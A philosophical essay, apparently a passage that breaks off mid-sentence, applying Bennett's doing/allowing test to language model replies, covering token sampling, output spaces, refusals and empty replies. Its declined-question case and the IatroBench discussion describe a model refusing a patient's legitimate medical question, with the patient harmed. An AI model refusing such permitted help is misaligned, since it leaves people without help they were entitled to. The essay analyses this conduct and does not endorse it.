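# Bennett's test for doing and allowing, applied to language models

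## What is the difference between doing and allowing, and why is it hard to apply to a language model?

The distinction between doing and allowing separates two ways a person's conduct can lead to an outcome. Suppose a tree falls, and it would have stayed up if a woman had behaved differently. She may have felled it, or she may have seen it leaning and let it fall, though she had a rope and the time to use it. Most people think these cases really differ, and many think the difference matters morally when the outcome is a death. Philosophers disagree about what the difference is.

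Jonathan Bennett, a New Zealand-born philosopher who taught at Cambridge and later at Syracuse University, worked on the difference between doing and allowing from the 1960s to the 1990s and proposed an unusually exact test for it. Roughly, a person does something when only a small share of the ways they could have moved would have led to it, and allows it when nearly all of them would have. Bennett had human bodies in mind. Language models can also harm people by what they write and by what they leave out, but it is not obvious how his test applies to them, or whether it applies at all.

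### Push, Kick and Stayback

In *Morality and Consequences*, his 1980 Tanner Lectures, Bennett told three stories about a vehicle on ground that slopes down to a cliff. Their usual names come from his later paper *Negation and Abstention* (1993), where the man in the stories is called "Agent". In Push, the vehicle stands on the slope with its brakes off; Agent pushes it, and it rolls over the edge. In Kick, the vehicle is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it; Agent kicks the rock away, and the vehicle rolls over the edge. In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling, and Agent could put a nearby rock in its way but does not.

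Push is a clear case of doing and Stayback is a clear case of allowing, so any account of the distinction has to classify both correctly. Kick is harder because people naturally say that Agent "lets" the vehicle roll on by kicking the rock away, and they use the same word for Stayback. Bennett still groups Kick with Push. In both, the vehicle smashes because of something Agent did, while in Stayback it smashes because of something he didn't do. Bennett concludes that the verbs "let" and "allow" are poor guides to the distinction between doing and allowing.

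Many philosophers disagree with Bennett about Kick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* groups it with "safety net" cases, where someone removes a barrier that would have stopped a harmful process, and describes four positions on them. Warren Quinn, like Bennett, counted them all as doings. Others follow Philippa Foot and count them all as allowings, because the agent only clears the way for a process already under way. Jeff McMahan and Fiona Woollard sort them case by case; for McMahan it matters, among other things, whether the person who removes the barrier also supplied it. The fourth position puts them in a category of their own. Jonathan Schaffer has challenged the second position by pointing out that in many guns the trigger works by removing a barrier, so if every removal is an allowing, many shootings may count as allowings too.

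Agent need not be idle in Stayback. Bennett has him move his fingers, smile and make a daisy chain while the vehicle rolls to its destruction. So a person can allow something while doing something else, and Bennett sees no need for a special class of "negative actions". He locates the negative element in a fact about Agent's conduct, that he does not put the rock in the vehicle's way, and almost anything Agent might have done would have made that fact true.

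Much of common-sense morality rests on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if doing harm is no worse than allowing it, then nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, or to bombing civilians where that reduces the total number of deaths, and there should be an outcry at the failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, accept that doing harm is no worse in itself, but nearly everyone else denies it. Psychologists have found that people judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency they call omission bias. Language models show the same bias when people ask them for advice. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 dilemmas, each in two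 versions. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will put it down only if told to; in the other, the friend will do so unless told to stop. A model that recommends staying out of it both times has favoured inaction over either result for the deer. The eight models did this in between 6% and 55% of the dilemmas. This finding concerns models' advice about other agents' choices, and it leaves open whether a model's own replies count as doing or allowing.

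### How a language model produces a reply

A language model handles text as tokens rather than individual letters. Tokens are common words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols, and the full list of them is the model's vocabulary. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, show how engineers build this list. They start with single characters, find the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, make that pair a new token, and repeat. The string "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" once "d" stands for "ab", and then "ede" once "e" stands for "dc". On a large body of text, this procedure turns most common words into single tokens. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-3.2, about 200,000 for GPT-OSS and 262,144 for Gemma-3.

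Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability of coming next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling, and adds it to the text. The model computes a fresh set of scores for the longer text, and so on, one token at a time.

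Temperature controls how often the model samples less probable tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives them probabilities of about 73% and 27%. The higher-scoring token's probability rises to about 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 62% at a temperature of 2. Baptista and colleagues note that as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into a fixed rule that always takes the most probable token. But at any temperature above zero, the formula gives every token a nonzero probability.

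The vocabulary includes an end token, and the reply ends when that token is drawn. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of each of its tokens in turn and of the end token after the last one. If the tokens in a two-token reply have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the end token then has probability 0.9, the reply has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. A reply can also be empty, which happens when the end token is drawn first. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of symbols, explicitly including the empty string.

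A reply can also end because it reaches a length cap. The developer who calls the model sets a maximum number of tokens, and generation stops there, even in mid-sentence. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, every response carries a label with the reason it ended, and the labels differ for a natural finish, a reply that reached the cap and a request to use a tool.

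A model uses tools to act outside the conversation. A developer tells the model which operations are available, such as sending an email, searching the web or deleting a file, and what format a request for each must take. When the model produces text in that format, it makes a tool call. The program that carries out the call is part of the harness, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the code that wraps around a model, builds its prompts, processes its answers and calls external tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose a user wants to delete an old file. The model writes the name of the deletion tool and the name of the file, and its turn ends. The harness deletes the file, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may then make another tool call or write its final answer. Long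 autonomous tasks repeat this loop many times.

### Where the distinction gets stuck

A person can stand still while events continue, as when Agent keeps his hands in his pockets and the vehicle goes over the cliff without his help. A language model has no close counterpart to this. It computes nothing between calls, and each call returns one of an enormous number of possible outputs. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than sixteen billion sequences of just two tokens. The closest a model can come to standing still is to give an empty reply, which is still an output. According to Anthropic, empty replies from Claude take two or three tokens.

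Refusals make matters worse. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) includes instructions for an automatic grader, under which a refusal "declines to do what the user asked, or redirects without doing it". That sounds like Stayback, since it describes something that does not happen. Yet the refusal is itself a piece of text. The model generates it token by token, by exactly the procedure that would have generated the answer, and a person reads it and reacts. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, treats them as events with effects of their own, which can compound a user's distress or put them off seeking care. (Some refusals involve no such text. Anthropic's safety classifiers can end a response and label it a refusal. The puzzle here is about refusals that a model puts into words.)

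The common rule of thumb that moving is doing and keeping still is allowing can't distinguish a language model's polite refusal from its recipe for poison, whichever way one reads "moving". If producing text counts as moving, every reply in words is a doing, including both of these. If only physical movement counts, a model never does anything, even when its tool call wipes a hospital's records, because the harness ran the deletion.

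The philosopher Alan Donagan's more careful test is also hard to apply to a model. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not exercised her agency, as though she had been asleep. That is usually easy to imagine for a person. For a model, it could mean that nobody called it, that it returned an empty output, or that the request went to another model, which Anthropic suggests developers try after a refusal. The user might get no help in the first two situations and full help in the third, so the verdict would depend on which situation we choose, and Donagan's test does not specify one.

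Three cases illustrate the problem. In each, the outcome depends on the model, in that at least one other reply would have led to a different result.

In the dangerous instruction case, a user asks a model how to make a poisonous gas at home. The model gives steps that work, and the user could not have made the gas without them. The user follows the steps, and a neighbour ends up in hospital.

In the case of the declined question, a patient who is about to run out of a medicine asks late at night how to reduce the dose safely. The model could answer correctly, but it replies that it cannot advise on this and that the patient should see a doctor. The patient stops the medicine abruptly and becomes seriously ill. The case is adapted from a real pattern. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark, scores the clinical harm in what responses contain separately from the harm in what they leave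 out. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), the benchmark collected 3,600 responses from six models to 60 clinical scenarios. In its motivating example, a psychiatrist got detailed guidance on reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. Flat refusals of medical questions are rare, however. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models in nine languages and found refusal rates between zero and 0.44%. But it counted only replies that explicitly declined and offered nothing of substance, so it would have missed a referral with a little general advice attached.

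In the case of the empty reply, the same patient asks the same question, but the model ends its turn without any text or tool call. The patient again stops the medicine and falls ill. Empty replies also happen in practice, though Anthropic reports that they typically come just after a tool has returned its result, when the model treats its turn as complete. Because the patient, the question and the illness are the same as in the case of the declined question, any difference in the verdict must come from the difference between a refusal in words and no words at all.

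Bennett's test is meant to give an answer in all three cases because it compares how much of what the agent could have done would have led to the outcome with how much would not. The test does not depend on whether anything moved, which is why critics have challenged it with examples of people who keep perfectly still.

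## How does Bennett's test classify a piece of conduct?

Bennett's test comes from his argument in *Whatever the Consequences* (1966) about a woman in labour who will die unless a doctor crushes the head of her unborn child. If nobody operates, she will die and the child will live. Some people hold that the doctor must not operate, because operating would be killing the child, while not operating would only be letting the woman die. Bennett wanted to know what the difference between killing and letting die amounts to when the doctor is equally confident that each choice would lead to a death and intends neither death.

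Bennett worked out his answer on a simpler case, in which Joe kills a calf. Joe moved his body, the calf died, and it would not have died if he had not moved as he did. Bennett interpreted the last condition in terms of proportions. Joe killed the calf if relatively few of the other ways he might have moved would have led to its death, and he let it die if almost all of them would have. The condition can't require that every other movement would have left the calf alive, because Joe still killed it if he cut its throat when he could have shot it instead. It also can't require only that some other movement would have left the calf alive, because that is just as true if he let it die.

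Bennett kept this idea for nearly three decades but changed its name several times. In the 1980 Tanner Lectures, he called it the difference between positive and negative "instrumentality", or between what happens because a person did something and what happens because he didn't. In *Positive and Negative Relevance* (1983), he replaced "instrumentality", which he thought was a poorly chosen word, with "relevance". He also said he had been wrong in 1966 to describe the line as one between doing and letting. In *Negation and Abstention* (1993), he called the everyday distinction "making/allowing" and kept "positive/negative" for his own analysis of it. His book *The Act Itself* uses the same terms. In its chapter *Positive/Negative* (1995), he holds that you allow something to happen if explaining it takes only a negative fact about your behaviour. In a note later added to the 1983 paper, he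 rated the 1993 version better than the one in the lectures, and the book's version best.

Bennett moved away from ordinary verbs like "kill" because he wanted to draw a line with no moral content and then investigate whether it matters morally. If a houseplant dies of drought, people's willingness to say that I killed it depends largely on whether watering it was my job. Bennett also left out what the person knew, for the same reason. Someone who didn't close the gate at a railway crossing, and had no idea that he could, still has negative relevance to its being open. His ignorance may excuse him without changing the classification.

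### The procedure

The test applies only if the outcome depended on the person's conduct, which means that they could have behaved in such a way that it did not happen. The Emperor of Japan could not have closed the railway gate, so his conduct has no relevance to its being open, either positive or negative. If the outcome did depend on the person's conduct, the 1993 version of the test goes roughly like this:

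1. Fix the outcome and the time. In Push, the outcome is the vehicle's destruction, and the time is the moment when Agent pushes. In Stayback, the outcome is the same, and the time is the last moment at which he could usefully have put the rock in the vehicle's way.
2. Gather the facts about the surroundings at that time that bear on the outcome, such as the slope, the cliff, the position of the rock and whether the vehicle is already rolling.
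3. Find the relevant fact, which is the weakest fact about Agent's conduct that, together with the surroundings, guarantees the outcome.
4. Draw a square to represent Agent's behaviour space. Each point stands for one completely specific way in which he could have moved, and staying still is among them. Then draw a line with all the movements that would have led to the outcome on one side and all those that would not on the other.
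5. Compare the two areas. If the movements that lead to the outcome fill only a tiny part of the square, the relevant fact is positive and the outcome is a doing. If they fill nearly all of it, the relevant fact is negative and the outcome is an allowing.

The third step depends on the word "weakest". One fact is weaker than another if it rules out fewer possibilities. In Stayback, suppose that Agent smiled and then turned and walked away. The fact that he smiled doesn't guarantee the vehicle's destruction, since he could have smiled while moving the rock. The fact that he turned and walked away does guarantee it, but is stronger than necessary, because the vehicle would also have gone over the cliff if he had stayed to watch. The weakest fact that guarantees the destruction is that he did not put the rock in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. If I go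 jogging while you drown, my jogging would explain your death, but so would the weaker fact that I did not rescue you.

In Push, a vehicle is stationary on a slope. There are countless things Agent did not do, such as resign from his job or stand on his head, but none of these facts, added to the vehicle's situation, implies that it will end up at the bottom of the cliff. That follows only if we add that he pushed it hard enough to start it moving. Kick works the same way. The rock would have stopped the vehicle, so the crash follows only if we add that Agent dislodged the rock.

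The third and fourth steps are closely connected. The weakest fact that guarantees the outcome is that Agent moved in one or another of all the ways that would have led to it. That fact corresponds to the entire region on the outcome's side of the line, so measuring the region tells us whether the relevant fact is positive or negative. The quantity to look at is

$$s = \frac{\text{size of the region that leads to the outcome}}{\text{size of the whole square}}$$

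Bennett makes this comparison but doesn't use the symbol *s*. In Push, *s* is close to 0 because nearly everything Agent could have done would have left the vehicle where it was. In Stayback, *s* is close to 1 because only a few of Agent's possible movements would have got the rock into place.

A positive fact can cover movements that have almost nothing in common physically. Woollard's *Most Ways I could Move* gives the example of proposing marriage, which a person can do by kneeling, by skywriting or by putting a ring in a dessert. The fact that someone proposed is still positive, because there are far more ways to move without proposing than ways to propose.

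### Why the test uses facts, and why the word "not" doesn't matter

Bennett avoids relying on negative actions because it is unclear whether there are any. Whether there are depends on what an action is. On the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's view, actions are facts about agents, so John's not moving a rock can be one action and his keeping both feet on the ground another, and some actions can be negative. On W. V. Quine's view, an action is a concrete chunk of space and time that includes everything John is doing at that moment. We can describe this chunk in negative terms ("he isn't moving the rock") or positive ones ("he is smiling"), but the chunk itself is neither negative nor positive.

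Bennett thinks Jeremy Bentham went wrong here. Bentham defined negative acts as those that consist in keeping at rest, yet he counted not paying a debt as a negative act without asking whether the debtor was keeping still at the time. A debtor can fail to pay while running for a train. Bennett avoids this problem because he needs only the fact that the debtor did not pay, so he doesn't have to explain what actions are.

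We can identify a negative sentence by looking for words like "not", but the same fact can often be stated negatively or positively. For example, "George is no longer in the armed forces" and "George is now a civilian" may report the same fact. If the test depended on wording, anyone could turn an allowing into a doing by describing it differently.

Bennett invented two verbs to show how easily a language could describe not doing something without using the word "not". To "pormit" a vehicle with a rock is to not put the rock in the vehicle's path, so we can say that the vehicle in Stayback smashed because Agent pormitted it. To "ose" a gate is to not close it. The "not" in this definition doesn't show that "ose" is a negative verb, because people could have had "ose" first and learned "close" as the word for not osing something. "Close" would then look like the negative verb.

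Bennett's test classifies Agent's failure to move the rock the same way whichever of the two verbs we use to describe it. The same movements make either description true, and they fill nearly the whole square.

Bennett took the idea behind this from Immanuel Kant and the twentieth-century British philosopher A. J. Ayer. Kant considered the judgement that the soul is non-mortal. It has the form of a positive statement, but it only removes the mortal things from an infinite range of possibilities and places the soul somewhere among the rest. On this view, a negative proposition excludes a small part of the possibilities and leaves nearly everything else open, while its opposite, the positive proposition, excludes nearly all of them.

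This also explains why "Don't go to Sri Lanka" is usually easier to obey than "Go to Sri Lanka". Almost any way of spending the year will satisfy the first command, and some will probably be no burden to you. Only a narrow range of plans will satisfy the second, and all of them may be burdensome.

Bennett did not think the idea could work for every proposition. Applying it to "Roses are red" would require measuring how much of the space of all possible worlds that proposition covers, and nobody has a general way to do that. So he restricted the idea to the possible movements of one body at one time. Under his theory, a fact is therefore negative only relative to a particular square, which leaves open whether any fact is negative in itself.

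### Measuring the square

Bennett measures regions by how specific they are, so two equally specific descriptions of a movement get equal areas. For example, a description of an object drifting north-east at 5 miles per hour is as specific as one of it drifting south-west at 7 miles per hour, if both allow margins of 1.5 degrees and 1 mile per hour. Counting points would not show that one region is larger than another, because there are infinitely many slightly different ways of walking slowly northwards and infinitely many ways of not doing so.

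This works because we have objective measures of space and time. It would fail for colours, because nobody can say whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue". Even some descriptions of movement are not clearly comparable, such as an exact account of the path of a man's right hand and a vague account of how his whole body moved. Bennett thinks this limitation is acceptable because the test requires only one comparison, between the regions on either side of the line.

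He makes that comparison with what he calls "echoes", which he used for Kick in the lectures and for Stayback in 1993. In the region of the square where Agent saves the vehicle, every movement gets the rock into the vehicle's path. Bennett thinks a few dozen fairly specific kinds of kick, push and the like would cover that region. He pairs each kind with an echo, a very similar and equally specific movement that doesn't save the vehicle. If a certain swing of the left foot would put the rock in place, its echo might be the same swing at a slightly different angle, so that the foot misses. To an onlooker, Agent would seem to be trying to block the vehicle and failing. The echoes don't overlap, so together they take up exactly as much of the square as the rescuing movements do, and they all lie on the side where the vehicle smashes.

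By itself, the pairing proves only that the rescuing movements fill no more than half of the square. They fill much less than half because the pairing leaves out many movements that would not achieve a rescue. Each rescuing movement has many similar movements that would fail, and Bennett pairs it with only one of them. Countless other movements, such as making a daisy chain, do not resemble a rescue at all.

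Suppose, for example, that 40 equally specific kinds of movement would save the vehicle, and that each has 50 near misses of the same size, none of which overlap. If each kind of movement takes up one unit of the square, the rescues take up 40 units and the near misses take up 2,000. The rescuing share is then at most 40/2,040, or about 2%, and counting movements that look nothing like a rescue would lower it further. In general, if each rescuing movement has *k* such near misses, the rescuing share is at most 1/(1 + *k*).

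Most readers will probably accept, without doing any arithmetic, that *k* is large in Stayback. It is less clear that the method really measures *k*. Woollard, who defends Bennett's general approach, argues that Bennett's way of matching echoes for specificity fails.

### Uneven divisions and missing verdicts

Summaries of the test often use the word "most", which loses something. In Woollard's definitions, a fact about someone's conduct is negative if most of their possible movements would have made it true, and positive if most would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an agent's relevance to an outcome positive if most of the ways she could have behaved would not have led to it, and negative otherwise. On either wording, an outcome that 60% of someone's possible movements would have produced counts as allowed.

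Bennett's own version is stricter. In 1966 he wrote of "relatively few" and "almost all", and in 1993 he required one region to be "by far" the larger. If neither region is by far the larger, Bennett says, the test gives no answer. Suppose a man stands on a board balanced across a log, and a bell will ring if the board tips left but not if it tips right. If about half the ways he could move would tip it left, whether the bell rings depends on what he does, but his conduct is neither a doing nor an allowing.

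Bennett doesn't specify the percentage at which a verdict begins, so the zone without a verdict has no exact boundaries. The zone is also hard to reconcile with an early aim from the lectures, where he wanted his two classes to cover every case in which a person's conduct makes them in some way responsible for an outcome. By 1983 he claimed only that his analysis sorts most cases.

Bennett's stricter 1993 wording helps with at least one awkward example. Woollard describes a man who is almost completely paralysed and can only leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it down further. Either way of pressing calls a nurse. Because two of his three options call her, the test seems to imply that he merely allows her to be called, which is plainly wrong. Woollard's own remedy is to be more careful about which movements count as possible. But if we treat the three options as equal in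 size, two-thirds is not an overwhelming share, so the 1993 wording gives no verdict. That is better than a wrong verdict, but still unsatisfactory, since the man obviously does call the nurse. The problem also returns if he could press the button to nineteen different depths, because nineteen of his twenty options would call her and the test would again count the call as an allowing.

The example also shows why the size of one region is never enough to classify conduct. Twenty kinds of movement would be a small part of most people's repertoire, but they are about 91% of it for someone so disabled that he can make only twenty-two. Bennett also raises the possibility that a region might include almost everything a normal person could do and still be a small fraction of what someone with extraordinary powers could do. The same movements, with the same effects, can therefore count as a doing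 for one person and an allowing for another.

### What happens when the outcome is a matter of chance?

Bennett assumes that each way of moving either leads to the outcome or does not, so a clean line divides the square. In 1993 he acknowledges that he is "pretending determinism" for simplicity, although real conduct often only changes how likely the outcome is.

The lectures contain a looser version for such cases. A person is instrumental in an outcome if it happens and their conduct raised its chance from zero or raised it to certainty. In Push, Agent's conduct does both. If I open the gate at a railway crossing, and this raises your chance of being hit by a train from zero to 10%, my conduct does only the first. If a train then hits and kills you, I am positively instrumental in your death, although Bennett would not say that I killed you. If I withhold a medicine, this raises your chance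 of dying this week from zero to 10%, and you die, I am negatively instrumental in your death, although I have not let you die. So the line between positive and negative still applies at low probabilities, where "kill" and "let die" seem too strong.

Bennett draws his squares only for the all-or-nothing cases. His verdict about the gate makes sense if the line separates movements that leave your chance of being hit at zero from those that raise it, since only a few of my possible movements would open the gate. Cases in between are harder to classify. For example, conduct that raises a chance from 10% to 60% meets neither condition in the lectures. The 1983 paper allows that conduct can also be relevant to an outcome by affecting its probability less drastically. But if every available movement leaves some chance of the outcome, we need a cut-off for how high a chance puts a movement on the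 outcome's side of the line, and Bennett does not give one. Moving the cut-off from 20% to 50% could change the sizes of the regions, and so the verdict.

### Doing and allowing, action and omission

Some philosophers separate the distinction between doing and allowing from the distinction between action and omission, though the two are easily taken to be the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they seem to differ in some cases, although these cases are disputed. Philippa Foot's example is an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up. He does not merely allow it to be spoiled, even though the spoiling consists in something he did not do. The encyclopedia also describes a potential benefactor who rings an attorney to cancel a payment that would have saved a starving child. The benefactor acts, but seems only to allow the child's death.

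Woollard adds the case of a man who is drowning within reach of a life preserver. Moving it out of his reach is an action, but she thinks it may count as merely allowing him to drown. It seems easier to justify than holding his head under water, because you might be permitted to take the life preserver back to save five other people, but not to hold him under for that purpose. It also seems harder to justify than failing to throw him a life preserver, because you could not take it from him just to protect your savings. She concludes that common-sense morality gives weight both to the distinction between doing and allowing and to the distinction between action and inaction.

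In all of these cases, Bennett's test matches the distinction between action and omission. Ringing an attorney and moving a life preserver both take fairly specific movements, so the test puts the deaths that depend on them on the positive side. The actor could have missed the performance in any number of ways, so it puts the spoiled evening on the negative side. In *Most Ways I could Move*, Woollard therefore treats the test as an account of action and omission, keeping those terms although Bennett wanted to replace them with "positive and negative facts". But Bennett meant the test as an account of doing and allowing, and Woollard (2010) presents it as one of the best such accounts in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*.

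Below, "doing" and "allowing" have Bennett's meaning. An outcome is a doing if it depends on a positive fact about the agent's conduct, and an allowing if it depends on a negative one. If someone takes away the drowning man's life preserver, his death is therefore a doing, even if Foot or ordinary speakers would describe it differently.

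## What are a language model's possible movements?

Bennett's square contains every way a person could have moved. A language model has no body, so its square must contain something else, and the obvious candidate is the set of outputs the model could have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses machine agents such as self-driving cars. It reports Frances Kamm's point that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, and Woollard's view that how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to the people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that do not exist yet. It mentions no attempt to apply Bennett's test to what an AI system writes, so the construction below starts from Bennett's definitions.

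### The output space

Suppose a vocabulary has *V* ordinary tokens plus an end token, and a reply can have at most *L* ordinary tokens. The output space is the set of all sequences of between zero and *L* ordinary tokens, each closed by the end token. (A reply that runs into the cap counts as closed too, because nothing follows it.) There is one empty sequence, there are *V* sequences of one token, *V*² of two, and so on, so the total is

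$$N = 1 + V + V^2 + \dots + V^L = \frac{V^{L+1}-1}{V-1}$$

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per output can produce about 10<sup>5000</sup> different sequences. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by 100,000, so about 99.999% of them are the full 1,000 tokens long, and nearly all of those are gibberish.

The space of possible outputs should include the empty reply, although it is only one output among 10<sup>5000</sup>. Bennett considered leaving immobility out of his squares, which would have avoided some awkward examples, but he included it as the "null way" of moving because a person can be responsible for what happens when they keep still.

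The same sequence can do very different things in different conversations. "Yes" is a harmless reply to someone who asks whether Paris is in France, but a deadly one to someone who asks whether a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. This isn't a problem for Bennett's test, because bodily movements vary in the same way. As Bennett points out, the movement that dislodges a rock in one place might score a goal in another. He needs only the movement and the surroundings together to settle what the person did. For a model, the surroundings include the conversation so far, the harness and whoever will read the reply.

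In one respect, the output space covers more than Bennett's square does. Bennett admitted that some conduct consists of directing one's thoughts rather than moving, and that he did not know how to include it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is made of tokens, so it is part of the output sequence even if the user never sees it.

The output space is also finite, and it is doubtful whether Bennett's square is. Bennett argued that it must be, because a person has finitely many neurons and each can be in finitely many relevantly different states. Woollard replies that pushing a vehicle takes time. The person's movement depends on the states of their neurons throughout that time, and unless time is discrete, those states can unfold in infinitely many ways. A model's output is a sequence of discrete tokens, and the cap limits its length, so we can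 in principle compare two regions of the output space by counting the outputs in each.

### One token, one reply or a whole run?

Bennett's test also requires a specified time period. For a model, this could be the period in which it chooses a single token, writes a whole reply, or produces a run of many replies and tool calls.

If each movement is a single token, the model has only 100,001 options, including the end token, but one token seldom determines the outcome. In the dangerous instruction case, the model might begin with "Sure" and still go on to refuse. To say which first tokens lead to the neighbour's illness, we need to know what the model would have written next. We could count those later tokens as part of the model's conduct, but then we are considering the whole reply, or we could count them as part of the surroundings, which treats the model's own words like the slope in Push.

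A further problem with the case of the declined question is that the verdict would depend on how the model continues after tokens that it almost never produces. For an allowing, Bennett fixes the time at the last moment when the person could usefully have acted. The model could have added good advice at any point until it drew the end token, so the last useful moment is that draw. Only one of the 100,001 options ends the reply there. The patient's illness counts as a doing if the model would have given the advice after any other token, and as an allowing if most other tokens would have led to nothing useful.

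The whole reply is a better match for a bodily movement. Woollard represents a movement as a function that gives the length of each muscle at every moment from start to finish. A reply likewise assigns a token to each position from first to last. The "time" is then the whole turn, and the surroundings are whatever was in place when the turn began. Treating the whole reply as the movement also fits how people use models, since a user usually acts on a finished answer.

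A run of twenty replies, each up to 1,000 tokens long, allows about (10<sup>5000</sup>)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>100,000</sup>, sequences, far more than a single reply does. A bigger difficulty than size is that the outcome can depend on the model at several times in a run, and these may not get the same verdict. Suppose a model tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. An hour later the user mentions that they are about to take it, and the model does not correct the mistake. The poisoning is a doing relative to the first reply if few of the model's possible first replies would have recommended that dose. It is also an allowing relative to the second reply if nearly all of the possible second replies would have left the mistake uncorrected.

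A human version of this is the case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Poisoner, in which someone poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the person who drinks from it every afternoon. Jason Hanna argues that failing to give the warning would be a failure to prevent the earlier act from becoming a killing, and would not itself be a killing. He also thinks that such a failure is morally worse than merely allowing a stranger to die, though not as bad as doing harm. Separate verdicts on the morning and the afternoon seem appropriate here, and a single verdict on the whole day would hide one of them.

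Judging whole runs can also change a verdict just because the run is long. Suppose a model could warn someone of a danger at any turn, and 1% of its possible replies at each turn contain the warning. On one turn, 99% of the possible replies lead to harm, so the model counts as allowing the harm. Over 100 turns, if shares multiply from turn to turn, the share of runs that never contain the warning is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, and the test gives no verdict. Over 500 turns the share is about 0.7%, and the model counts as doing the harm. Yet its behavior is the same in each case, since it never gives the warning. Bennett's rule about the last useful moment prevents this change in verdict because it picks out a single turn, however many came before it.

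For these reasons, the unit below is the whole reply, and runs are best taken one turn at a time.

### What counts as possible?

In the widest sense, a possible output is any sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary that fits within the length cap. This includes replies that the model could produce only by luck. Suppose a child is trapped in a safe, and a parent asks a model for the six-digit combination. The model has no way of knowing it, but one of the million six-digit strings it could write would open the safe. If it writes anything else and the child dies, the model counts as having allowed the death under this definition.

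Bennett accepts the same result for people, though it may sound absurd. He imagines a woman who dies in a fire and would have lived if anyone had woken her with a phone call at midnight. You and I did not call her, and neither did the Emperor of Japan, so all of us are negatively relevant to her death. None of us is to blame, because we had no reason to think a call would save her. Bennett is happy to say that each of us is negatively relevant to millions of states of affairs.

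A narrower sense would include only the outputs that a model can compose on purpose. This would exclude the lucky combination, but it would make the classification depend on what the model knows, which Bennett wanted to avoid. The boundary would also be hard to find. A model may give the right dose for one phrasing of a question and the wrong dose for another, and it is unclear whether such a model is able to give the right dose.

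In a third sense, the possible movements are only the sequences that the software drawing the tokens can produce. Many systems discard improbable tokens before each draw, for example by keeping only the 40 most probable. At most 40<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>1602</sup>, full-length sequences then remain, which is about one part in 10<sup>3398</sup> of the original space. Discarding tokens can also remove every sequence of a certain kind. If no token that could begin a refusal is among the top 40, and none of the remaining sequences turns into a refusal later, the model could not have refused in this sense.

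In greedy decoding, the limiting case, the software always picks the most probable token, so a given conversation leads to exactly one reply and the whole square shrinks to a point. If that reply is the recipe for poisonous gas, no possible output would have avoided the neighbour's illness. One side of Bennett's line is then empty, and the model's conduct is no more relevant to the illness than the Emperor of Japan's is to the open railway gate.

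This is hard to believe. At a temperature slightly above zero, the same model would almost always write the same recipe, but the formula would give every other sequence a tiny probability. There would then be sequences on both sides of the line, and the test would apply again. A change too small for any user to notice would determine whether the reply was relevant.

One could say that doing harm doesn't require an alternative. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* argues for this with a variant of a case by Frances Howard-Snyder. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor. If Sassan had hesitated, a second assassin, Baxter, would have shot Victor from behind a bulletproof shield. Victor was going to die whatever Sassan did, but Sassan still did him harm. If that is right, the lack of an alternative does not show that the greedy model's recipe was irrelevant to the neighbour's illness.

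Sassan could have moved differently, though, even if Victor would have died anyway, while the greedy model has only one possible output. This difference matters for a repair to the test that Woollard has proposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she suggests asking whether most of the agent's possible movements would have left the relevant fact true, instead of whether most would have led to the outcome. Few of Sassan's possible movements would have involved shooting Victor, so the relevant fact about him is positive. But the greedy model's only possible output gives the recipe, so the repaired test would classify the neighbour's illness as something the model merely allowed, which seems worse than finding no relevance.

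I think this definition of "possible" is too strict. If the state of John's brain settles what he will do next, then in this sense he can move in only one way, and Bennett's test would never apply to him either. Bennett needs a looser sense, which holds the surroundings fixed and lets the person's conduct vary. For a model, the corresponding sense is the widest one, which includes every sequence that the vocabulary, the cap and any enforced format permit. Temperature and cut-offs then affect how much weight an output should get, but not whether it belongs in the space.

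### Forms with few options

An enforced format can leave a model with very few possible outputs. Suppose a company uses a model to screen orders for a toxic pesticide, and the software permits only three answers: "approve", "approve with note" and "deny". The model approves an order, the company ships the pesticide, and the buyer poisons someone with it. Two of the three answers would have led the company to ship the pesticide.

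The model's situation here is like that of the nearly paralysed man, who has three options, two of which call a nurse. In both cases, the outcome counts as allowing under the looser "most" wording, and as neither doing nor allowing under Bennett's stricter wording. Neither result is satisfactory, since choosing "approve" looks like a clear case of doing.

Adding answers to the form makes things worse. If each answer gets an equal share, the verdict on an approval changes as follows.

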